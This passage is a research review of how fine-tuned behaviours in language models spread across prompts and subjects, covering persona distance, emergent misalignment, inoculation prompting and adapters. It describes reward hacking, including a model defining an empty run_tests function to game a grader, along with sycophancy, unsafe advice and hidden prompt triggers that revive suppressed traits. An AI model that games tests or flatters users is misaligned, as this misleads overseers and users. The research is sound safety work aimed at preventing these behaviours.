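Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to explain why some behaviours spread in this way and others don't. A *persona* is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a language model shows across tasks. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without a system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. On this account, if the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the part the two share and the behaviour spreads. Fine-tuning under a prompt that evokes a more distant persona mostly changes a part specific to that persona, so the behaviour doesn't spread.

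Their measure of spread is

narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that ask for the behaviour. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. For reward hacking (here, gaming the tests that check a program), the rates were 69.0% and 69.5%, so the behaviour had spread completely. Low narrowness indicates spread only if the model learned the behaviour, since a model that learned nothing would also score about zero.

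The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: goblin mentions, short reasoning, reward hacking and sycophancy. They trained each model on each behaviour under 15 prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. In the sycophancy data, users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model praised them. The researchers tested for sycophancy by counting how often the model confirmed wrong answers.

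Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt was from the default of no system prompt. They placed the prompt before 10,000 web texts, averaged the model's internal states at the last token, and compared that average with the one for no system prompt. Distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four behaviours. Prompts further from the default tended to confine what the model learned more, but distance left much of the variation unexplained. Zhao and colleagues say that distance predicts which of several prompts will better confine a behaviour, but not how far a given behaviour will spread.

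These correlations don't show that a persona is responsible. A prompt that changes the model's internal states a lot is also easy for the model to detect, so the model may tie a behaviour to it more readily for that reason alone. The distance measure would be high under either explanation. The list of prompts includes a string of random characters, which affects the internal states but doesn't describe a persona.

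They also tested which tokens' internal states the learned behaviour depends on. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced the states at certain tokens with the original model's and checked whether the behaviour became rarer. When a behaviour had stayed narrow, replacing the states at the system prompt had more effect, but when it had spread, replacing them at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same under every prompt, had more effect. For example, replacing one layer's states at this marker lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46% in a model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt. Each replacement is a causal test within one model, but the link between its effect and how narrow the behaviour stayed is again a correlation across models.

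### Moving a prompt closer to the default

The stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed how far a behaviour spread. In the first, the researchers trained one behaviour with no system prompt, then a second behaviour with a system prompt. The second behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first stage.

Narrowness fell most when both stages taught the same behaviour, from 63.5 to 4.8 points for mentioning goblins and from 51.0 to 5.8 for reward hacking. These figures exaggerate the effect, because the first stage had already taught the behaviour under many prompts. Under prompts other than the second-stage one, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers after the first stage alone, 0.4% after the second stage alone, and 68.0% after both. Adding the second stage to the first therefore raised goblin mentions under other prompts by about 22 points. For reward hacking,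 the corresponding rise was smaller, from 64.5% to 71.0%. Pairs of different behaviours avoid this exaggeration. In one such pair, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 after goblin training.

In the second experiment, they used ordinary web text unrelated to the behaviours to train the model to answer under one prompt as it would under another. They then taught it each behaviour under the first prompt. The table shows results for "Playful", a prompt taken from the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

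| First stage | Distance of Playful from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful imitates the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful imitates an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful imitates a competitive person | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated prompts | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

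Bringing Playful close to the default let sycophancy and reward hacking spread almost completely. But goblins stayed mostly confined even after the distance had fallen by 94%, so something besides distance keeps that behaviour confined. In the control (last row), distance hardly changed, yet the narrowness of sycophancy fell by 9 points and that of reward hacking rose by 7.5, so differences of that size in the other rows mean little.

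The intervention also has a second interpretation. Training a model to answer under Playful as if the prompt were absent teaches it to ignore the prompt, which may make the prompt harder to use as a feature later. So the experiment shows that how a model treats a prompt affects how far later behaviours spread from it, but it doesn't establish that they spread through a shared persona.

The result in the first row does not easily explain the original goblins. Under a prompt much like OpenAI's, the habit stayed largely confined in a small model, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because an equal relative rise can leave a wide gap in percentage points. The reused outputs, or the much longer training of a commercial model, may explain any remaining difference.

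### A penalty that keeps default behaviour fixed

If the training data never show what to do without the prompt, developers can supply that information. Zhao and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which they call *persona-preserving regularisation*:

loss = loss on the task under the training prompt + w × change in the model's answers under the default prompt

The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the old and new models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. The weight w sets how much this term counts. One variant drops the explicit penalty and mixes the original model's answers under the default prompt into the training data. Those answers are disambiguating examples because they fit the rule "mention goblins when the prompt is present" but not "always mention goblins".

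With the penalty, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 4.5% of answers under other prompts, down from 39.4%. Under the training prompt, the rate rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking under other prompts fell only to 24.5%. The penalty limited spread to many prompts that the model hadn't seen in training, even though it applied to one prompt.

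They also tested it in reinforcement learning on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The grader called a function named run_tests, so a model could earn full reward for a wrong solution by defining an empty version of that function. They trained Qwen3-4B under a "Programmer" prompt and tested it under that prompt and three others, one of which forbade reward hacking.

| Training | Accuracy, Programmer prompt | Reward hacking, four prompts |
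|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 41.8–54.7% |
| With the usual penalty on changing the policy | 40.7% | 0% |
| With the default-prompt penalty | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The usual penalty also stopped the hacking, but it lost more of the gain in accuracy. The default-prompt penalty kept most of that gain and suppressed hacking far better than an inoculation prompt, an instruction present only in training that asks for the unwanted trait. The difference in hacking is reliable, but the small differences in accuracy between methods aren't, because accuracy varied by several points between the three runs of each method.

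The model also stopped hacking under the Programmer prompt, where the penalty didn't apply, so this success isn't really an example of confining a behaviour to its context. The researchers suggest that the penalty made the exploit so rare across contexts that reinforcement learning seldom sampled it, and so seldom rewarded it. That would explain why the penalty prevented reward hacking here but only confined it in supervised fine-tuning, where the examples demonstrated the hack directly. Some hacking remained under a fifth prompt that explained the loophole and asked the model to use it, with a rate of 7.6% at the smallest weight tested.

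### From medical advice to home repairs

Trained behaviour can also spread from one subject to another. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect and also tested 12 open models. One of the sentences they asked models to complete was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a revenge attack with a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 open models showed emergent misalignment in both training runs.

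Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how a behaviour's spread to other subjects depends on how well the model learned it. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. In one example, a beginner asks which skateboarding tricks to try first, and the answer recommends large flights of stairs without protective gear. A language model then judged how often each fine-tuned model gave unsafe advice on its training subject and on others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and DIY.

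Across hundreds of runs, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹, the *probit* function, converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The intercept α sets the rate on the new subject when the rate on the training subject is 50%. The slope β says how many steps the new subject moves along the curve for each step on the training subject.

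For example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time is at 1 on the curve. With a slope of 0.63 and an invented intercept of −0.5, its position for DIY is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.13, which corresponds to unsafe DIY advice 55% of the time. The table compares this slope with one of 0.37.

| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe DIY advice, slope 0.63 | Unsafe DIY advice, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
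| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

With equal intercepts, the shallower slope gives less spread only when the model has learned the behaviour well. Below 50%, it gives slightly more.

For each pair of subjects, runs from all five models lay close to a single line. For medicine and DIY, the line explained 97% of the variation. The fit was this close partly because the researchers varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, so some runs learned almost nothing and others learned the behaviour nearly perfectly. Such a wide range makes a close fit easier to get. Predicting results for a model left out of the fit is a harder test. The typical error for these predictions was about 10 percentage points for unsafe advice, and in 7 of 50 tests the prediction was worse than using the held-out model's own average.

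OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception. Training that made its extreme sports advice much more dangerous changed its medical advice comparatively little. Its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

The rates also depend on how the answers are judged. The main judge rated 25.4% of the medical and DIY answers unsafe, but only 4.3% of the same answers counted as misaligned under the stricter rubric used by Betley and colleagues. Much of what spreads in these experiments is therefore bad advice rather than malice. The straight-line relation held under both standards.

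### Regularisation and layers

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether two common methods against overfitting would limit spread in Qwen2.5-14B: LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones, and weight decay, which keeps weights small. Neither changed the slope by more than 0.13. These methods could reduce unsafe DIY advice, but mainly because the model also learned less of the unsafe medical advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs with less spread at a similar or lower training loss.

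Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about stopping early. In the runs where insecure code had caused broad misalignment, they looked for the last saved copy of the model that was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. The test could miss a small increase in misalignment, but the skill developed far enough ahead of the detectable misalignment to suggest that early stopping can do more than trade one for the other at a fixed rate. Early stopping worked less well for medical training, which is closer to the tasks in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues.

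Restricting training to certain layers had a larger effect on the slope. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three layers gave the shallower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

Since a shallow slope alone doesn't guarantee less spread, they also matched early-layer and late-layer runs whose rates of unsafe answers on the training subject were within two points of each other. Late-layer training lowered the rate on the new subject by a median of 2 points across all 1,450 comparisons, but by a median of 28 points in the 376 where both models gave unsafe answers on the training subject at least half the time. Most of these comparisons come from one model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the size of the effect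 in other models is less certain.

By contrast, models trained on sycophantic legal or medical answers were about as sycophantic on finance, security and sport as on the training subject, and the choice of layers to train made little difference. The form of the data may explain this. In the training examples, a user gives a name, states a false belief and asks nothing else, and the model agrees. If the test questions have the same form, a model can generalise along "somebody states a belief" and ignore the subject. Unsafe advice has no such uniform cue, because different things make an answer dangerous in medicine and in carpentry.

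### Persona or location?

The results about prompts suggest that behaviour spreads when training changes a persona shared between contexts, while the results about layers suggest that the spread depends on where in the model the weights change. Each account explains something the other doesn't.

Studies of models' internals provide independent support for the persona account. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found internal patterns in OpenAI models that correspond to misaligned personas, including a toxic one that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models on bad data strengthened patterns for sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened those for refusal and for the assistant's identity. Directly strengthening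 or weakening single patterns changed the rate of misaligned answers.

An experiment that blocks such patterns during training comes closest to separating the accounts. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 patterns in layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Changing any one of them could cause misaligned answers in the original model and reduce them in a fine-tuned one. The researchers then added a penalty that stopped fine-tuning from pushing these patterns in the harmful direction. Averaged over six subjects, misalignment on unrelated questions fell by 93%, while the bad advice the model was trained to give became only about 4% less frequent in relative terms. Blocking random patterns was much less effective.

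In one version, only the first twenty layers were trained. Misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%, which suggests that training the early layers is not enough on its own to spread the behaviour widely. With several more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned, apparently through other patterns in the same part of the network. The 20 patterns are therefore an important route for the spread, but not the only one.

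In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports an even larger reduction, from 27.7% to 0%, after removing a set of persona directions from the model's internal states throughout training. Removing random directions had no effect. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning the behaviour at all, rather than just stopping the behaviour from spreading. The experiment also tested only one model.

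*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, a 2026 study of Qwen2.5, found that training on insecure code with LoRA moved the model towards a misaligned-persona direction, while training all the weights moved it away. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar slopes for the two methods in the same model family. They used advice rather than code, so the results may not conflict, but both would be hard to explain with a persona account that relies on one fixed direction.

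The explanation based on location also applies where personas seem irrelevant. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Early layers again gave steeper slopes than late ones. But location can't explain why the same training procedure confines a behaviour under one prompt and spreads it under another, or why the choice of layers matters for unsafe advice and hardly at all for sycophancy.

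The accounts may also describe the same process. If the persona patterns are in the middle of the network, changing only the last three layers can't alter how the model computes them, so both accounts predict less spread from late-layer training. But a persona at one depth suggests that spread would drop sharply once training is restricted to layers beyond it, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found a mostly gradual decline. They also added an unsafe direction to the model's internal states without training. This produced the most unsafe advice in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

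A better test would vary both factors at once by training early, middle or late layers on the same unsafe advice, with and without a penalty that holds the persona patterns at their original values. It would compare only models that learned the advice equally well. If a changed persona causes the spread, the penalty should remove most of the difference between training early and late layers. If the choice of layers matters in its own right, training early layers should still spread the behaviour further. Researchers could also use Zhao and colleagues' 15 prompts in this design to test whether a prompt's distance from the default still predicts narrowness when only the last layers change.

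## Can words in the prompt decide which feature is used or learned?

A model can treat its prompt as a feature, for example by mentioning goblins only under the system prompt it was trained with. A prompt can also name the feature the model should use in the rest of its input. Developers can add such words when they use a finished model, which leaves its weights unchanged. They can also add them during fine-tuning and remove them afterwards, to influence what the model learns.

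### Steering a finished model

In January 2023, Si and colleagues also tested how far a prompt with sixteen ambiguous examples can steer their two GPT-3 models. They used film and restaurant reviews, toxic and harmless comments, pairs of sentences in which one might follow from the other, and yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Of the two models, davinci had only been pretrained, while text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions. Both tended to use sentiment in the reviews, and neither showed a clear preference between features on the comments. On the sentence pairs and the questions, davinci tended to use surface features, such as whether one text repeats the words of the other, while text-davinci-002 tended to use meaning. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" repeats every word of "the lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't follow from it.

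The comparison can't establish that human feedback caused this difference, because the models also differed in their pretraining data and the instruction training may have included similar tasks. The paper describes text-davinci-002 as both instruction-tuned and trained with human feedback, and doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature by changing the prompt in one of four ways:

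- **Label words:** They replaced 0 and 1 with words that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long".
- **Instruction:** They described the feature at the start of the prompt.
- **Explanation:** After each example they added a stock sentence, for instance that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1.
- **Disambiguating examples:** They replaced half of the sixteen examples with ones that only the chosen feature fits.

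The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature, which competed with the dataset's usual label. The first row gives the average across all the tasks, and the other rows come from the sentence pairs.

| Alternative feature | No steering | Label words | Instruction | Explanation | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all tasks | 30.5% | 54.9% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
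| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 76.4% | 66.0% |
| Contains a negation | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Length | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| Word overlap | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 42.3% | 51.9% |

Two label words were enough to make the model sort texts by genre almost every time, but nothing made it use word overlap reliably. The model's strong preferences were also hard to change. In the reviews, it kept using sentiment even when instructions or disambiguating examples favoured punctuation.

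The most surprising result is in the last column, where the model averaged 51.6%, less than it did with stock explanations. A learner that discarded every rule contradicted by an example would have scored 100%, since eight of the sixteen examples contradicted the usual label. Si and colleagues suggest that a model given examples partly recognises a task it has already learned, rather than only working out a rule from them. This would explain why a hint about the task can help more than evidence about the rule.

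The best method also depended on the model. For davinci, instructions lowered the average for the alternative feature by 2.4 points, while disambiguating examples raised it by 18.6.

These percentages come from older models and don't carry over to current ones. Si and colleagues cite work from 2023 which found that the ability to override prior associations emerges with scale. But the underlying problem persists in the OLMo3 copies that switched between doing sums and continuing a series.

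### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in capital letters, but every answer in the training data is in both capitals and Spanish. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, created this situation by rewriting the answers to school mathematics problems. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, it learned to use both Spanish and capitals, even in ordinary conversation.

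They then put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and changed nothing else. With the prompt removed for the test, the model now answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. They call the added instruction an *inoculation prompt*.

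They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives the share of its answers that showed exactly one of the two traits, under two system prompts.

| Training prompt asks for | Test prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | Helpful assistant | 1% | 3% |
| Neither trait | Helpful, concise assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | Helpful assistant | 35% | 4% |
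| Spanish | Helpful, concise assistant | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | Helpful assistant | 0% | 100% |
| Capitals | Helpful, concise assistant | 0% | 96% |

The model trained without inoculation scores near zero in both columns because it learned the traits together. The model trained with inoculation separated them, even though no training answer was in capitalised English or uncapitalised Spanish. But the result for capitals more than doubled when the test prompt also asked for concise answers, so results from a single test prompt can be misleading.

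Inoculation can also work when the traits occur in different answers. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on data in which half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half had a prompt asking for Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

The more practical tests concern emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on answers written to game their evaluation, and on odd artistic tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three caused some misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced it in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

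Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method directly to a shortcut feature in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* and published in the same month. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this relationship, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

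The model was trained with an inoculation prompt stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by relying on this shortcut. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead were much less effective. Training normally and then telling the finished model that any score is possible in any category was also much less effective.

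Wichers and colleagues found similar benefits in three other settings. They reduced a model's tendency to write programs that pass only the visible test, its agreement with users' wrong answers, and the toxicity of its replies to Reddit posts. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective.

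Both papers studied supervised fine-tuning, in which the training answers are fixed. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, so a prompt that asks for cheating can also increase the amount of cheating that gets rewarded. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a drawback. It also cites a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. The method can therefore work despite this drawback.

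### Why would asking for a trait prevent it?

Tan and colleagues propose that a training example changes a model less when the model already expects its content. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the option in the example. For a choice between two options, the gradient of this loss with respect to the difference between their scores has size 1 − p, which shrinks as p rises.

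Suppose the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without an inoculation prompt and 95% of the time with one, and uses capitals 1% of the time either way.

| Trait and training prompt | Probability p | Loss | Push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, no inoculation prompt | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Spanish, prompt asks for Spanish | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Capitals, either prompt | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

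The prompt cuts the initial push towards Spanish to about a twentieth of its size without the prompt, and leaves the push towards capitals unchanged. Most of what the model still has to learn is therefore to use capitals. Tan and colleagues argue that models generalise broadly by default, so the capitals also appear when the prompt is removed.

If this account is right, prompts that produce the trait more strongly before fine-tuning should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues measured both for every prompt they tried. The correlations were 0.57 for reward hacking in the model Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the ambiance shortcut. These are high enough to help a developer choose a prompt, but they leave much of the difference between prompts unexplained.

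Tan and colleagues also ran a causal test. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German under the prompt "You are Alice" and Spanish under "You are Bob", then trained it on German answers only.

- With a helpful-assistant prompt in this later training, German spread everywhere, including to Bob.
- With "You are Alice", Bob kept speaking Spanish.
- With "You are Alice" but without the earlier lessons, the model spoke German as Bob.

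The last two cases both used the words "You are Alice", so the protection must have come from what the model had learned to expect of Alice. This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. Results were weaker in a similar experiment with Spanish and capitals, where a name linked to capitals suppressed them less well than a direct instruction did.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Wichers and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, none of their inoculation prompts made the Qwen 2 base model game a test, yet fine-tuning with the same prompts reduced this behaviour. The prompts can't have worked in this case by making an already familiar behaviour more likely. The model may have learned early in fine-tuning to cheat when the prompt asked for it, which would have reduced the pressure to cheat in general.

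In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on number lists from a copy of GPT-4.1 that was told to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude the prompt described.

### When the prompt becomes the shortcut

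In the Spanish experiment, every training example carried the same prompt, so the data fit "always write in capitals" and "write in capitals when the prompt mentions Spanish" equally well. If the model learns the narrower rule, removing the prompt also removes some of the capitals.

Riché and colleagues summarise an objection to the earlier results. Training with a fixed prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, even a trait the prompt doesn't mention, which they call *conditionalisation*. Some of the apparent success of an inoculation prompt would then come from testing the model under a different prompt from the one used in training. This change of prompt would weaken wanted traits as well as unwanted ones.

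Some of the experiments behind the objection replaced the inoculation prompt in training with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus. Such a sentence doesn't make the unwanted trait more likely, so any suppression at test time would have to come from the change of prompt. Others rephrased the inoculation prompt in up to thousands of ways, so the model couldn't depend on a fixed wording. If the fixed wording had been suppressing the wanted trait, that trait should return.

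Both predictions held in four of seven settings. Irrelevant prompts suppressed at least one trait, though usually only moderately. Rephrasing restored at least some of the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted trait too. Only the second prediction held in the Spanish-and-capitals setting, where irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait. In the other two settings, the results for rephrasing were unclear, and in one of them so were the results for irrelevant prompts. The experiments used small models and a single training run for each data point, so the pattern is more informative than any individual result.

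Conditionalisation can't be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment included a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working inoculation prompt but didn't mention faulty code. Its wording was just as fixed, but it did not prevent misalignment. The prompt's meaning therefore matters, at least in that setting, though in other settings part of the effect comes simply from changing the prompt. Rephrasing the prompt can't show exactly how large that part is, because varied wording may also weaken genuine inoculation.

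The objection is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found about system prompts in general, that behaviours spread less from prompts further from the model's default. It also matters for safety, because a trait that depends on the training prompt is still in the model, and similar prompts may bring it out.

Riché and colleagues tested models trained with inoculation prompting on four kinds of prompt that contain no instruction to behave badly. Some negated the inoculation prompt, such as by telling the model it is not a malicious, evil assistant. Others copied the prompt's sentence structure, used its key words innocently, or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds could produce misaligned answers, which a developer who tested the model only under an ordinary prompt would have missed.

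### Replacing the prompt with removable weights

Riché and colleagues avoid depending on a prompt by putting the unwanted trait into a LoRA adapter, a set of added weights that they can later detach.

1. They train an *inoculation adapter* on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze it and leave it attached while they train another adapter on the real task data, which show both traits. The model already produces the unwanted trait, so the task adapter has less reason to learn it.
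3. They discard the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

Inoculation adapters work even for things a model can't do when asked. In one setting, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. "Oui" becomes "vcr". The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. An inoculation prompt failed because the model could not use the cipher on request. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

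Inoculation adapters also worked better than prompts did for hate speech, which the model refused to write when asked, and for sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably.

Riché and colleagues compared three versions in nine settings with models from five families. The plain version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. A second version, which learns when to weaken the inoculation adapter, kept more of it. The third, which also adjusts the task adapter, kept about as much as ordinary fine-tuning but suppressed the unwanted trait less than the plain version.

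The versions that kept more of the wanted trait also had more unexpected triggers. In three settings where inoculation prompting had created triggers, the researchers found no new ones with the plain adapter, a few weak ones with the version that adjusts only the inoculation adapter, and several clear ones with the version that adjusts both. Even the clear ones were much weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

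Averaged over the nine settings, the adapters gave better combinations of suppression and retention than the other methods tested. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and the advantage over the best alternatives may be small.

The controls are more convincing. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so extra weights alone are not enough. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, which looks like conditionalisation again. The model may have tied what it learned to the presence of the adapter, as it can with a fixed prompt. Detaching the adapter removes that trigger, but it may also remove some of the wanted trait, which could be one reason the plain version retains less of it.

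### Adding examples without the unwanted trait

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduces *stratified inoculation prompting*, which uses the inoculation prompt on only some of the training examples. The method needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These get a variety of prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and all the other examples get the inoculation prompt.

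The clean examples disambiguate both traits. In the Spanish case, a clean example would be an English answer in capitals under an ordinary prompt. It contradicts both "always speak Spanish" and "write in capitals only when the prompt mentions Spanish". Standard inoculation provides no evidence against either rule.

In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training positions. With 10,000 positions, 500 clean examples would appear five times each, and mixed examples would fill the other 7,500. The researchers tested six pairs of traits, such as French paired with capitals, or technical terminology paired with harmful financial advice, and trained each model three times.

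In all six settings, when prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the models showed it less often than after standard inoculation. They also kept more of the wanted trait on average, and they showed less emergent misalignment in the three settings with harmful advice. The improvement also held for kinds of prompt that the researchers had left out of training.

Repeating clean examples could have caused these gains even if the prompts had stayed the same. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore repeated the same examples equally often but put the inoculation prompt on all of them. This helped, but less than the full method. The two conditions had identical answers and differed only in the prompts on the clean examples, so the remaining difference must come from those prompts. This is strong evidence that words in the training prompt affect which traits a model generalises.

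Repeating the small clean set until it made up 25% of training also reduced leakage, to about the level seen with 25% or 50% distinct clean examples. But the clean examples have to show the wanted trait. When the researchers replaced the French clean answers with ordinary ones that had neither trait, the model spoke little more French than it had before fine-tuning.

The method's main drawback is the work of finding the clean examples. If some of them contain the unwanted trait, the model is trained on that trait under ordinary prompts and learns to show it there. In the experiments, such errors increased leakage substantially. The opposite error, putting the inoculation prompt on a clean example, did little harm. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore inoculate it. But the errors in the experiments were random, and a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest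 cases of the unwanted trait.

Stratified inoculation didn't remove the unwanted trait completely. The model still showed the trait when a prompt asked for it, and on ordinary prompts it showed the trait more, on average, than a model trained on a full set of clean data. The main comparisons don't include inoculation adapters, so we can't tell from them which of the two methods works better. An adapter doesn't need clean examples of the wanted trait, but it does need separate data that show only the unwanted trait.

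Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to limit the remaining access to the unwanted trait. Replacing some of the mixed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced the trait under that prompt roughly in proportion, so replacing half the answers left about half the trait. They also trained models to show the trait only when the prompt contained a password. Wrong or slightly altered passwords produced much less of the trait than the correct one. A provider could delete the correct password from users' requests before the model receives them. They did not search systematically for other prompts that would get around the password.
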